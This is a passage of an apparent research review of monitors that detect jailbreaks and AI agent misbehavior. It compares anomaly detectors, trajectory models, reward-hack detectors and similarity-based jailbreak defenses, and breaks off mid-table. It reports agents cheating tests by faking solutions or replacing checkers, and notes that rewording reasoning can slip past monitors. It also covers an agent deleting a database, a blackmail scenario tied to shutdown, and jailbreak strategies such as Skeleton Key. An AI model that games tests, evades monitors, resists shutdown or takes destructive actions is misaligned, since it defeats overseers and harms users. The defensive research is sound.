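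The detector did much worse on automatically generated attacks. Piet and colleagues tested it on GCG and AutoDAN, two attacks that add machine-generated text to a request and were absent from the dataset. Among the prompts that got a harmful answer, the detector caught 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks. Their other method, active monitoring, caught 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks.

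Active monitoring tests whether a jailbreak works for several kinds of harm, instead of comparing the prompt with earlier prompts. When a moderation filter marks a model's answer as harmful, a language model separates the user's prompt into the jailbreak and the request it carries. The system then inserts ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, into the jailbreak and sends them to a test model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the original prompt.

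This method assumes that a new jailbreak, like earlier ones, unlocks many kinds of harmful answer. For general-purpose jailbreaks, this seems safer than assuming that they resemble known ones or look unusual. The method misses jailbreaks that work for only one request, and it can't start until the model has produced a harmful answer. It also has no obvious counterpart for an agent that misbehaves without any attack.

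### Anomalies in a model's activations

Some researchers look for misbehavior in unusual activity inside a model, because its answers may be hard to check. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" did. In addition problems, for example, the models with "Bob" accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. They fitted a detector to the models' activations on easy "Alice" questions, then used Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the activations on harder questions were from these. The detector distinguished "Bob" questions from "Alice" questions with an AUROC of 0.95.

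The names may have made this too easy, since any prompt without "Alice" was unusual for the detector. So in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used 16 names for each role and tested on names the detector hadn't seen. With one detector on the Mistral model, this made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition. They then tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules on two models. The table gives the average and best AUROC for four tasks.

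| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Judging city populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Judging sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Detectors worked well on arithmetic, but on the other two tasks some were no better than guessing. The best scores also overstate the performance an operator could expect, because an operator wouldn't know in advance which detector to pick. Detectors also scored low with Llama on three tasks missing from the table, but on those tasks Llama hadn't learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name, so there was little to detect.

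The detectors that saw no test data in advance had average AUROCs across tasks of 0.51 to 0.85 on Mistral and 0.58 to 0.76 on Llama. The local outlier factor, which compares how sparse the area around an item is with the areas around its nearest neighbors, did best on Llama. Switching methods rarely helped on difficult tasks. Across tasks and layers, the local outlier factor's results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the Mahalanobis distance.

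The detectors did about as well on questions where both roles give the same answer as on questions where the answers differ. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.83 when the answers match and 0.79 when they differ. So the detector responds to an unusual way of arriving at an answer, whether or not the answer is wrong. Johnston and colleagues wanted to detect this, but a reviewer would find that many flagged answers were correct.

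Distances between activations may also be vulnerable to deliberate obfuscation, according to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026). Their method instead estimates how well a small set of trusted examples explains a model's output, and flags outputs that the examples explain poorly. They tested it mainly on image models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's output. The method averaged 0.93 on a rating of defense effectiveness, compared with 0.83 for the next best method.

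### When most alarms are false

New misbehavior is likely to be rare, so most novelty alarms will probably be false. Suppose 100 of a million actions are unsafe, and the monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. It raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only one alarm in 112 is correct. The next table shows how this changes if the false alarm rate falls and the detection rate stays the same.

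| False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |

In practice, a stricter threshold would also catch fewer unsafe actions, and a 90% detection rate is already optimistic for new misbehavior. Feng and colleagues' test with both unfamiliarity measures had an average detection rate of 39.2%. At that rate, the first row would have 39 correct alarms and the same 9,999 false alarms.

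The false alarm rate can also rise far above 1% when harmless traffic changes. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, a language missing from the detector's known examples. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance added instead.

A novelty alarm can send a case to a person for review instead of blocking the action. In the example, reviewers would expect to find one unsafe action among 10,089 random actions, but 90 among the same number of alarms. Reviewing those alarms at two minutes each would take about 336 hours, which may be worthwhile if the unsafe actions are dangerous enough. Piet and colleagues propose a similar role for active monitoring. They think its 1% false alarm rate may be too high for automatic retraining but acceptable for showing analysts possible new threats.

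Review can also reduce later false alarms, because the operator can add harmless cases to the known examples. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations, the share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%. Average detection across the seven new kinds of misbehavior and the familiar kind of unsafe conversation stayed at 44.8%. It is unclear from this experiment whether the additions also made misbehavior in Swahili look more normal.

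However, review helps only if it finishes in time to prevent harm. A company can study a new jailbreak the next day and still protect against later uses. If an agent is about to delete a customer database, the operator has to hold the action until someone reviews it, and the same delay then affects about 10,000 harmless actions in every million. Reviewing only groups of similar outliers, as Sangfor does, reduces the work but would miss an agent that deletes a database once.

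## Experiments on the recorded actions of AI agents

A record of an agent's actions is harder to match against stored examples than a prompt is, because a jailbreak prompt usually contains the whole attack. The agent's record may contain dozens of ordinary steps, and the harm can lie in their order, in a missing step, or in a mismatch between an action and the task.

Order matters, for example, when an agent has to back up a database and then delete the original. If it deletes the original first, the backup is worthless, even though the record contains the same two commands. An agent can also fail by leaving out a step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes an airline agent that should have changed a customer's reservation but only looked up the customer's details and politely handed the case to a human. No command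 failed, and no single step looks like misbehavior.

Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted* mentions an agent that deleted PocketOS's entire database while trying to fix a credentials problem during a routine task. The same command would have been right if the user had asked for it. Agents can also get stuck in loops, such as going from A to B and back to A, where every step is acceptable on its own (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, *TrajAD*, 2026).

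### How averaging hides one bad step

A simple way to compare whole runs is to embed each step and average the vectors. The average doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so it can't distinguish the two database runs. Averaging also dilutes the effect of a single bad step.

Suppose a harmless run has 20 steps whose embeddings have length 1, and any two of them have a cosine of 0.5. In another run, an unsafe step $u$ replaces the last step, and its cosine with each safe step is 0.2. These values are invented. Dividing by 20 doesn't change a cosine, so we can work with sums. The squared length of the sum is 210 for the harmless run and 198.6 for the unsafe one, and the product of the two sums is 203.5. The cosine between the averages is therefore

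$$\frac{203.5}{\sqrt{210 \times 198.6}} \approx 0.996$$

If another safe step had replaced the last one, the cosine would have been 0.998. A monitor would have to distinguish 0.996 from 0.998 to tell an unsafe step from an ordinary change of plan.

A library of known unsafe examples doesn't solve this. Even if it contains an exact copy of $u$, the unsafe run has a cosine of only 0.34 with that copy, compared with 0.28 for the harmless run. If the library instead stores the average of the whole unsafe run, the monitor would match tasks rather than harms. The harmless run on the same task scores 0.996 and sets off a false alarm, while a run that contains $u$ in the middle of a different task scores only 0.23 when the two tasks' steps have a cosine of 0.1 with each other.

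If the monitor scores each step separately, an unsafe step with an exact copy in the reference set gets a cosine similarity of 1. But extra steps add false alarms, just as extra references do. If each harmless step has an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, the monitor flags 18% of harmless 20-step runs. It still can't detect missing steps or steps in the wrong order.

Embedding the full record as one text has similar problems, because many encoders average over the words. Encoders also accept only a limited amount of text. When Naagarajan and Streif compared three encoders, they cut the agent's text to 4,000 characters, so anything an agent did after that point had no effect on the embedding.

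### From averaged steps to a model that reads them in order

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, tested averaging on agent plans. The test contained 1,000 normal plans and 836 faulty ones, and three standard outlier detectors looked for unusual averages. Advani reports the results as F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall $R$ (another name for the detection rate):

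$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best detector was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input. It had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.57, for an F1 of 0.69. The other two detectors had F1 scores of 0.55 and 0.53.

Flagging every plan in this test would give an F1 of 0.63, so these scores are worse than they look. The two weaker detectors' alarms were correct 45% and 43% of the time, compared with 46% for random alarms. Most of the autoencoder's alarms were correct, so averaging preserved some signs of a fault, but the detector still missed 43% of the faulty plans.

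Advani then fine-tuned the encoder on tasks paired with their plans, so that each plan has a high cosine similarity with its own task. This addresses the mismatch between actions and tasks, and it raised F1 to about 0.82. However, the fine-tuned encoder transferred poorly between plans written as plain-language commands and plans written as structured tool calls, so a company that changes the format of its agents' logs might have to retrain it.

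The final model, Trajectory Guard, reads the step embeddings in order. It learns to match plans with tasks and to rebuild the sequence of steps, so a badly ordered plan should be harder to rebuild. Its F1 was 0.88 on the plain-language plans and 0.94 on the structured ones, and its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 5% of normal plans. Some dilution remained because the model compresses each plan into 128 numbers. F1 fell from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of more than ten.

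Advani made the faulty plans by having GPT-5 insert one to three steps that sound plausible but don't belong. In one example, an agent that is checking roaming charges and upgrading a phone searches for new applications to download. Trajectory Guard was trained only on normal plans, so in a narrow sense all of these faults were new to it. But it was also trained to distinguish a task's own plan from the plans of other tasks, which is close to detecting a step that doesn't belong. Advani also chose the threshold using faulty plans that GPT-5 had made in the same way.

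On two outside collections with other kinds of failure, Trajectory Guard flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failed runs by groups of agents. Neither collection included normal runs, so the false alarm rate there is unknown. A detector that flagged every record in an unfamiliar format would have caught 100%. This is a real concern because the earlier encoder had trouble with formats.

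TrajAD shows how much a model can gain from reading the text of the steps instead of their embeddings. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on successful runs and altered copies that contained errors, loops or a failure to stop. When they left all tasks set in simulated physical environments out of the training data, the model still detected faults in those tasks with an F1 of 83.1%, compared with 83.8% when it had trained on them. The share of cases in which it found and described the first faulty step fell more, from 53% to 38%. The training data still included all three kinds of fault, so the result shows that knowledge of familiar faults carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

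### Distance from successful runs

Naagarajan and Streif used no examples of failure. They measured how far each run was from successful runs, as a monitor with a known-normal library does. Their agent, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A run succeeded if the database ended in the correct state. Only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded.

They compared two kinds of distance. One is the cosine distance between an embedding of the agent's text and the average embedding of the successful runs. The other uses the agent's activations $h_t$ just before each step $t$:

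$$z_t = \frac{\|(h_t - \mu)/\sigma\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of each activation over the steps of successful runs, and $d$ is the number of activations. A run's score is its highest $z_t$, so ordinary steps don't dilute the effect of an unusual one. The table compares the AUROC of these distances with that of simpler signals and of a language model judge.

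| Signal | All runs | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding of the run | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Activations, highest step | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Judge (Mistral, 24 billion parameters) | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Counting the steps worked better than the text embedding overall, and on airline runs it was almost as good as the activations. The judge labeled 99% of runs as failures. It had little evidence for telling successes from failures, because a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one and the judge had no access to the database.

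Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and found that most failures were omissions. Only 66 runs (11%) contained a step that made success impossible, and in the rest the agent stopped too early. On failures in which no tool had returned an error, the activations reached an AUROC of 0.624 and the text embedding 0.582, which is not clearly better than guessing.

The text embedding did much better on an earlier set of 165 runs in which GPT-4o played the customer. Its AUROC was 0.938 for failures in which the agent made a wrong change to the database and 0.750 for those in which it gave up. These figures are somewhat inflated because the 21 successful runs also served as the reference. Still, they suggest embeddings are better at detecting wrong actions than missing ones. This matters because more capable agents may fail through wrong actions more often than this small model did. On a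 related benchmark, replaying GPT-4.1's failed runs revealed a step that made success impossible in 63% of failures on shop tasks and 87% of those on telephone support tasks.

The results on the earlier runs depended heavily on the simulated customer. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with an open model as the customer and kept the agent's settings, the text embedding's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activations' AUROC rose from 0.781 to 0.810. The newer set had only 13 successful runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a drop that large suggests that a monitor tuned on one group of customers could fail on another, even if the agent stays the same.

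Some failures showed up only in the embeddings or only in the activations. In one run, the agent tried to exchange an order using an order number it had made up, #W0000000. The request read like any other exchange, so the run's embedding stayed close to normal, but the activations were unusual. Another agent's only action was to transfer the customer to a human, and that failure showed up in the embedding but not in the activations.

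The reference runs may also include failures that nobody noticed. When Naagarajan and Streif made failed runs 30% of the reference, the text embedding's AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.753, while the activations' AUROC hardly changed. They attribute the difference to how each reference is built. Most steps in a failed run are normal, so the run barely affects the activation reference, which is built from individual steps. The text-embedding reference is built from whole runs, so each failed run adds its full text.

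Averaging the step scores sometimes works better than taking the highest one. On the largest set of arithmetic problems, the average had an AUROC of 0.754 and the highest score had 0.733, because a wrong answer tends to make several steps slightly unusual. Averaging the scores differs from averaging the embeddings first, since each step's distance from normal is measured before the averaging.

Naagarajan and Streif set up the detector without any examples of failures, so every type of failure was new to it. This makes the experiment a fair test of the reverse design, although the detector compares each run with an average instead of with its nearest references. Most alarms would still be false at realistic failure rates, so Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs people should review.

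### Finding the step that went wrong

*TripletAD* (Wadhwa and Nath, 2026) uses step embeddings to find where a run failed. It trains a small network on top of a fixed encoder, using groups of three steps. In each group, the network learns to place a step closer to another of the same kind, faulty or normal, than to one of the other kind. Every group contains a faulty step, so the network sees the few labeled faults many times.

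The case study used 1,210 runs, each with one error that the makers of a benchmark had inserted at a known step. Wadhwa and Nath trained on 70% of the runs and picked the highest-scoring step in each of the rest.

| Runs | Average length | Random step | TripletAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 30 steps | 3.3% | 79.6% |
| Questions about videos | 2 to 3 steps | 46.7% | 65.0% |
| All test runs | – | 35.6% | 68.8% |

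The household result is more impressive because a random guess among 30 steps is rarely right. But random guessing can be too weak a baseline. On the shop runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, always choosing the last step matched the label 96% of the time.

The case study didn't test unseen types of failure. Wadhwa and Nath trained a separate detector for each kind of task, using labeled errors from the same benchmark, and didn't leave any type of error out of the training data. Training one detector on both kinds of task lowered accuracy on household tasks from 79.6% to 73.4%. Every test run contained an error, so the accuracy figures don't show how often the method would flag a step in an error-free run.

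The study shows that the encoder's 384 numbers per step contain information about faults that a trained network can use. An operator with a few dozen labeled failures could probably use them to find similar ones quickly, since scoring a step takes 0.17 milliseconds once its embedding exists.

### Runs that cheat the test

An agent can score well on a task by exploiting the test, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it can replace the program that checks its answer with one that always reports success. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, told agents to look for such exploits and collected 3,632 successful ones across 331 tasks, along with 2,352 honest solutions. They sorted the exploits into 11 overlapping categories. In the largest, with 2,243 runs, the agent wrote a program that passes the tests but implements no real logic.

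Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small encoder on these runs. Each run has three yes-or-no labels: whether it earned the reward, whether it did so by cheating, and whether the agent had been under instructions to cheat. For each pair of runs $i$ and $j$, training minimizes

$$\left( \|f_i - f_j\| - \frac{2\,\|R_i - R_j\|_1}{3} \right)^2$$

where $f$ is a run's embedding, scaled to length 1, and $\|R_i - R_j\|_1$ is the number of labels on which the runs differ. Runs with the same labels should end up at the same point, and runs that differ on all three should end up on opposite sides of the sphere. A logistic regression on the embedding then predicts whether the agent cheated.

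The table compares this detector with GPT-5.4 as a judge, using detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate. In the first row, another model had rewritten the agent's reasoning to remove mentions of cheating.

| What the detector reads | Judge, AUROC | Judge, detection rate | Encoder, AUROC | Encoder, detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and rewritten reasoning | 0.947 | 62% | 0.947 | 83% |
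| Actions only | 0.917 | 44% | 0.621 | 9% |
| Actions only, encoder retrained on them | – | – | 0.763 | 23% |

The two detectors' test runs differ, but on a shared set of 442 runs with rewritten reasoning, the judge caught 71% of the exploits and the encoder 91%. The encoder did better at a small fraction of the cost, as long as it could read the agent's reasoning. It depended on that reasoning much more than the judge did, and an agent could write different reasoning to hide its cheating. When Belenky and colleagues had a language model reword the reasoning in 30 runs that the encoder had caught, the encoder missed seven of them, even though the agents' commands were unchanged.

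Belenky and colleagues did not deliberately hold out any type of exploit from the training data. They split the runs by task, so the encoder had to recognize known kinds of cheating on new tasks. The comparison on 442 runs may also be too easy, because all the cheating agents had been instructed to cheat and none of the honest ones had. The researchers removed about a third of the exploit runs because the agents' reasoning still referred to that instruction, but subtler traces may remain.

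The researchers originally hoped to discover types of exploit automatically by grouping nearby embeddings, having a language model name each group, and retraining with the names as extra labels. This failed because the groups had almost no relation to whether a run was a hack. Agreement was 0.054 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A maintainer who looks for new kinds of cheating by clustering embeddings could run into the same problem.

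A judge needs no stored examples, so it can in principle recognize an exploit that nobody has put in a library, but its results vary widely. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 coding runs that cover 54 types of exploit. Claude wrote the runs, and software engineers checked them. The best of six judges, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one run at a time. The score averages the F1 for exploits and the F1 for honest runs, so random guessing would score about 50%. One cause of the low scores was excessive caution. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, flagged no honest runs but missed most of the exploits.

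GPT-5.2's score rose to 63% when it read ten runs together. Judges were also better at naming the type of exploit when more of the runs in the group were honest. Comparing a run with normal ones therefore seems to help a language model too, even though it can read each run in full. The judges were best at identifying exploits with a recognizable form, such as changed tests. They did much worse on exploits they could identify only by understanding the purpose of the task, such as the use of leaked information.

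Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined data from several sources, including TRACE, and got much better results from judges, the best of which had an AUROC of 0.962. But the four strongest judges with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on TRACE and another set of long runs with tools than on the remaining sources. Quan and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to detect exploits, leaving out one source at a time. Fine-tuning improved the model's AUROC on five of the six left-out sources. The sources share types of exploit, so this again shows transfer to new data but doesn't guarantee transfer to new kinds of cheating.

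### Warning signs inside the model

Zenity Labs used a detector to look for signs in a model's activations that the model was about to do something harmful. The detector found these signs only in data similar to its training data.

One detector used the difference between the activations of a normal model and those of a copy trained to misbehave. It told the two models apart perfectly, but it didn't react when researchers made the normal model begin a harmful answer or put it under pressure to misbehave in an agent task. The detector had learned to identify the copy rather than harmful behavior in general.

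Another test used 500 questions about medicine, law and security. The researchers wrote the start of a harmful answer, let the model continue, and trained a probe to predict whether the model would carry on with the harmful answer or correct itself. The probe was about 5 percentage points more accurate than always predicting a correction, with an AUROC of 0.80. The subject of the question could be predicted from the same activations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. A probe trained on one subject and tested on another gave no benefit in five of the six combinations. The test used written answers, so it is only indirect evidence about agents' actions, but the strong signal for subject is a concern for cosine similarity as well.

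The last test followed an agent that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the same executive plans to shut it down. Activations associated with desperation rose as the story escalated, but they gave no warning of blackmail that a reader of the transcript wouldn't also have had. Two versions of the story had the same first 12,704 tokens (words or parts of words). The activations were also the same up to that point and rose only after the text had changed.

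## Similarity matching in use: content moderation, rapid updates and a second judge

Social media companies use similarity matching at scale, mostly to find more copies of something a moderator has noticed. Researchers who defend language models have tried to use each observed attack to catch more than exact copies. Some generate variants of the attack, and others match on its strategy instead of its wording and leave the final decision to a language model. These systems respond quickly once someone has found a new attack, but there is little evidence that they catch its first use.

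### Containing a harmful trend

TikTok's system starts from seed videos, which are known examples of a trend. Moderators choose some after reading user reports. The system proposes others by looking for dense clusters of similar videos, and it reuses seeds whose earlier matches were mostly correct.

Liang and colleagues tested the system offline on 25 trends of 200 to 20,000 videos each, mixed with other videos chosen at random. They used 5% of each trend as seeds and scored each video by its highest cosine similarity to a seed. This gave an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.853 for a conventional classifier that had never seen these videos. Adding seeds helped until they made up about 10% of a trend, and hardly helped after that.

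In live use, adding the system increased the number of moderation actions by 10.3%. Liang and colleagues also checked three trends by hand.

| Trend | Videos in the trend | Found by similarity matching | Found by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 | 138 | 3 |
| 2 | 120 | 115 | 2 |
| 3 | 225 | 225 | 2 |

In the offline test, matching had seed examples of each trend, from about ten for the smallest to about 1,000 for the largest, while the classifier had none. A fairer comparison would retrain the classifier on the same seeds, although retraining causes the delay that TikTok wanted to avoid.

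The classifier's results are closer to what happens with a first-time case. It found only about 1% to 2% of the videos in each live trend. Its offline AUROC suggests it still ranked most unfamiliar harmful videos above random ones, so a lower threshold might have caught more. But harmless videos on the same subject would have been a harder test for both systems than random ones.

Until someone picks a seed for a new trend, the matching system can flag the trend's videos only if they resemble seeds from an older trend. Liang and colleagues didn't measure how often that happens. Searching for dense clusters could reveal a trend before a moderator notices it, but only after many similar videos have appeared, and someone still has to decide whether the cluster is harmful.

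Fast coverage helps when a harm repeats, but not when it happens only once. If a trend produces 200 videos a day, a one-day response lets about 200 through, while a five-day response lets through about 1,000.

### One observed jailbreak, many variants

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, applied the same idea to jailbreaks. They accepted that some new jailbreaks will succeed, and asked how well a developer can block similar ones after seeing a few. They had a language model read an observed jailbreak, summarize its strategy, and write similar prompts that ask for other harmful things, with 1,000 attempts for each strategy. Some attempts failed. In one, the model should have written a request for a bomb but wrote a request for a device to warn a community in an emergency.

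The test covered six strategies, each in a known form and in an unseen variant. For encoded attacks, the defenses had examples in the Caesar cipher or in numeric character codes, and were then tested on Morse code. For attacks that hide a request in an unfinished document, they had examples with tables and Python scripts, and were then tested on ordinary paragraphs. Most of the unseen variants modify a known method, and none is a new kind of harm.

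The best defense was a guard model fine-tuned on the generated prompts. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the rate of successful attacks by 99.6% on the known forms and 93.6% on the unseen variants. Without the generated prompts, about 12% of attacks succeeded across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

Another of the five defenses, called "Embedding", is a logistic regression on text embeddings, not a similarity monitor. It was trained on the observed jailbreaks, the generated prompts and 6,000 harmless prompts. Adding the generated prompts roughly halved the rate of successful attacks against it, but its performance dropped more on unseen variants than the fine-tuned guard model's did. These results are only indirect evidence about the nearest-reference rule.

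A third defense does use cosine similarity to find the five stored attacks closest to a new prompt. It shows them to a guard model, which makes the decision. This defense also held up better on unseen variants than the embedding classifier did.

Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response suits harms that are individually small, because the developer has time to fix the weakness before much damage builds up. The approach also depends on someone noticing that a jailbreak has worked. In their test, the developer can always find successful jailbreaks afterwards by analyzing the model's answers.

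Later work compared the effect of examples of other attacks with that of examples of the attack itself. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, put examples of refused requests into a model's context instead of retraining it. They tested Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that tells the model to answer everything and just add a warning to harmful content. It succeeded 53.4% of the time on average across three models. A fixed set of refusals lowered this to 40.6%, and refusals of a different jailbreak lowered it to 42.5%. Four examples of Skeleton Key itself lowered it to below 10%.

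Chen and colleagues also checked whether similarity search would find the right examples in a large library. They added examples of the Skeleton Key jailbreak to as many as 50,000 ordinary harmful requests. With 8 to 16 Skeleton Key examples, nearly all of the four closest matches to a new Skeleton Key prompt were other Skeleton Key prompts. A second jailbreak gave similar results, but accuracy was lower for requests translated into another language.

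So similarity search can recognize a technique from very few examples. The task was fairly easy, though, because Skeleton Key prompts repeat the same instructions and most library entries contained no jailbreak. The search always returns four entries, even for a harmless prompt, so the test did not measure how often a similarity threshold would raise false alarms.

### Matching on a summary of the strategy

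Two jailbreaks can use the same trick to ask for very different things, and their embeddings may then be far apart. In *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to solve this by embedding a description of the trick. A language model lists the strategies in a known jailbreak and combines them into a short summary, which they call the attack's essence. For example, one prompt tells the model to play an amoral character and write a drug recipe with emojis. Its summary mentions the amoral personality, the disregard for ethical rules, the playful language and the fixed format, but not the drug.

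When a new prompt arrives, the language model summarizes it in the same way. If the summary's cosine similarity to a stored summary is above 0.5, the system retrieves the five closest attacks. The language model then receives these attacks alongside the new prompt and classifies the prompt as harmful or not.

Xiang and colleagues tested the system on the attacks they had used to build the library, and on versions of these attacks rewritten with eight jailbreak methods, including ciphers, translation, reversed text and disguises as programming tasks. They also used difficult harmless prompts, some that only sound dangerous and others that are ordinary instructions disguised with jailbreak techniques. The table compares the system with Llama Guard 3 and two defenses from *Rapid Response*.

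| Defense | Attack success, original attacks | Attack success, rewritten attacks | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary matching with a judge | 5.82% | 5.71% | 2.18% |
| Embedding classifier | 36.40% | 44.69% | 12.27% |
| Guard model shown similar attacks | 71.47% | 80.26% | 1.90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.00% | 42.40% | 8.30% |

Attack success is the share of attacks that got a harmful answer from the protected model. That model refuses some attacks on its own, so a success rate of 44.69% doesn't mean the classifier detected the other 55.31%.

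The rewriting changed the wording of the attacks but deliberately kept their strategy, so the test measures how well the system handles new variants of stored attacks. Two automated attacks, which revise their prompts after each failure, also had no success against the system, compared with success rates of 98% and 12% against an undefended model. But they too started from prompts in the researchers' dataset. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't defend against an attack whose essence is missing from the library.

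The gain over the embedding classifier also can't be credited to matching alone, because a language model made the final decision. Xiang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed.

| Version | Attack success, rewritten attacks | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5.71% | 2.18% |
| Raw prompts matched, judge decides | 21.55% | 22.07% |
| Summaries matched, threshold decides | 35.41% | 36.29% |

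The last row shows the nearest-reference rule applied to summaries. Fewer attacks succeeded than with the embedding classifier (35.41% against 44.69%), but the rule flagged about three times as many harmless prompts. Without results at the same false alarm rate, we can't tell which is better.

Some of those false alarms follow from the design. If a harmless prompt uses the same role-play as a stored attack, a monitor that compares strategies should find a match. The judge is meant to clear such prompts because the underlying request is harmless. It did much worse when the system matched raw prompts instead of summaries. Xiang and colleagues didn't report how well the judge would do without retrieved attacks, so the library's contribution is unknown.

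The full system's result may also be somewhat optimistic. Xiang and colleagues tried six other settings for the threshold and the number of retrieved attacks. Across these settings, 9.1% to 11.9% of attacks succeeded, and the system flagged 3.3% to 10.2% of harmless prompts. The choice of language model mattered more. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 25.9% of attacks succeeded and the system flagged 17.2% of harmless prompts.

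### Cases that vote and cases that a model reads

CaseLaw, the moderation system from Xiaohongshu, also uses a model to prepare each post for matching, but it then decides by a vote among the retrieved cases, without a language model to reason about them. The model keeps the riskiest passages word for word and adds the post's main claim, topic and form of expression. Lu and colleagues compared this structured version with simpler inputs on 2,000 posts, half of them safe. Precision averaged over the two classes was 67% with the raw posts, 74% with ordinary summaries and 87% with the structured version. Ordinary summaries probably drop some of the wording that makes a post hostile.

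In another test, moderators labeled 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, and new exemptions from the rules then changed 10,000 of the labels. After the library received the new labels, CaseLaw's average precision fell from 84.6% to 82.9%. The average precision of Class-RAG, a system in which a fine-tuned language model reads the retrieved examples, fell from 79.5% to 66.0%.

This shows that a company can apply a new rule to familiar content by editing labels. It doesn't show how the system would handle unfamiliar content, because the library and the test posts came from the same collection. Lu and colleagues list the library's coverage and freshness among the system's limitations. The main results don't include how many posts went to human reviewers because the library had no close case, which would be a useful measure of coverage.

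A language model that reads the retrieved cases can spot differences that a vote would miss. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (2026) describes a system that uses known attacks to help a model work out the hidden request and strategy behind a prompt. The system substantially reduced the success of two strong attacks while rejecting few harmless prompts.

Retrieved cases can also mislead a judge. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave a model written rules, a borderline case and a set of past cases, then varied their facts and outcomes separately. The facts and outcomes of the past cases pushed the model's decision in opposite directions. The facts had a contrast effect, in which a case looks less extreme next to extreme ones. In a monitor, five blatant attacks could make a subtle one seem mild, even as their "harmful" labels push the judge toward calling it harmful.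 The experiment tested approval decisions, so the size of this effect in attack detection is unknown.

### General models against specialized supervisors

If a language model makes the final decision, an operator might do just as well without a library. BELLS, a series of benchmarks from the French AI safety center CeSIA, offers some evidence on this by comparing specialized safety products with general language models. For the 2025 edition, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn simply asked the general models to classify each prompt as harmful or benign (*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, 2025).

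One of the specialized products, LangKit, includes a nearest-reference monitor. Its injection score is a prompt's highest cosine similarity to any of 2,164 known attacks, according to *Navigating Threats* (2023) by WhyLabs, LangKit's developer. A request for a joke scored 0.26, a request to play an evil AI and explain how to bake a cake scored 0.57, and a question about stealing a car scored 0.79. WhyLabs expects this method to raise few false alarms but miss many attacks, because the range of possible attacks is large.

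In the 2025 test, LangKit caught about 23% of plain harmful requests and 55% of jailbreaks, and flagged 6.3% of harmless prompts. (The paper's summary table appears to swap the first two figures, judging by its breakdown of plain requests by type of harm.) LangKit caught 53% of requests about malware and hacking but only 7% of those involving harassment or discrimination. Gaps in a library could explain this unevenness. But Mariaccia and colleagues don't specify which part of LangKit they ran, so the results may not describe its similarity monitor.

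GPT-4 did far better. It caught about 87% of both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, and flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. It had an advantage because the researchers had also used it to label the test prompts before people reviewed the harmful ones. Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting misuse depends mainly on a model's general abilities.

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) revised that conclusion in *BELLS-O* after testing 33 systems. The table shows a specialized system and a general model for each task. The general model is GPT-5.2 for the first two tasks. For prompt injections, the table gives the highest detection rate of any general model.

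| Task | Specialized system | Detection rate | False alarm rate | General model, detection rate | General model, false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
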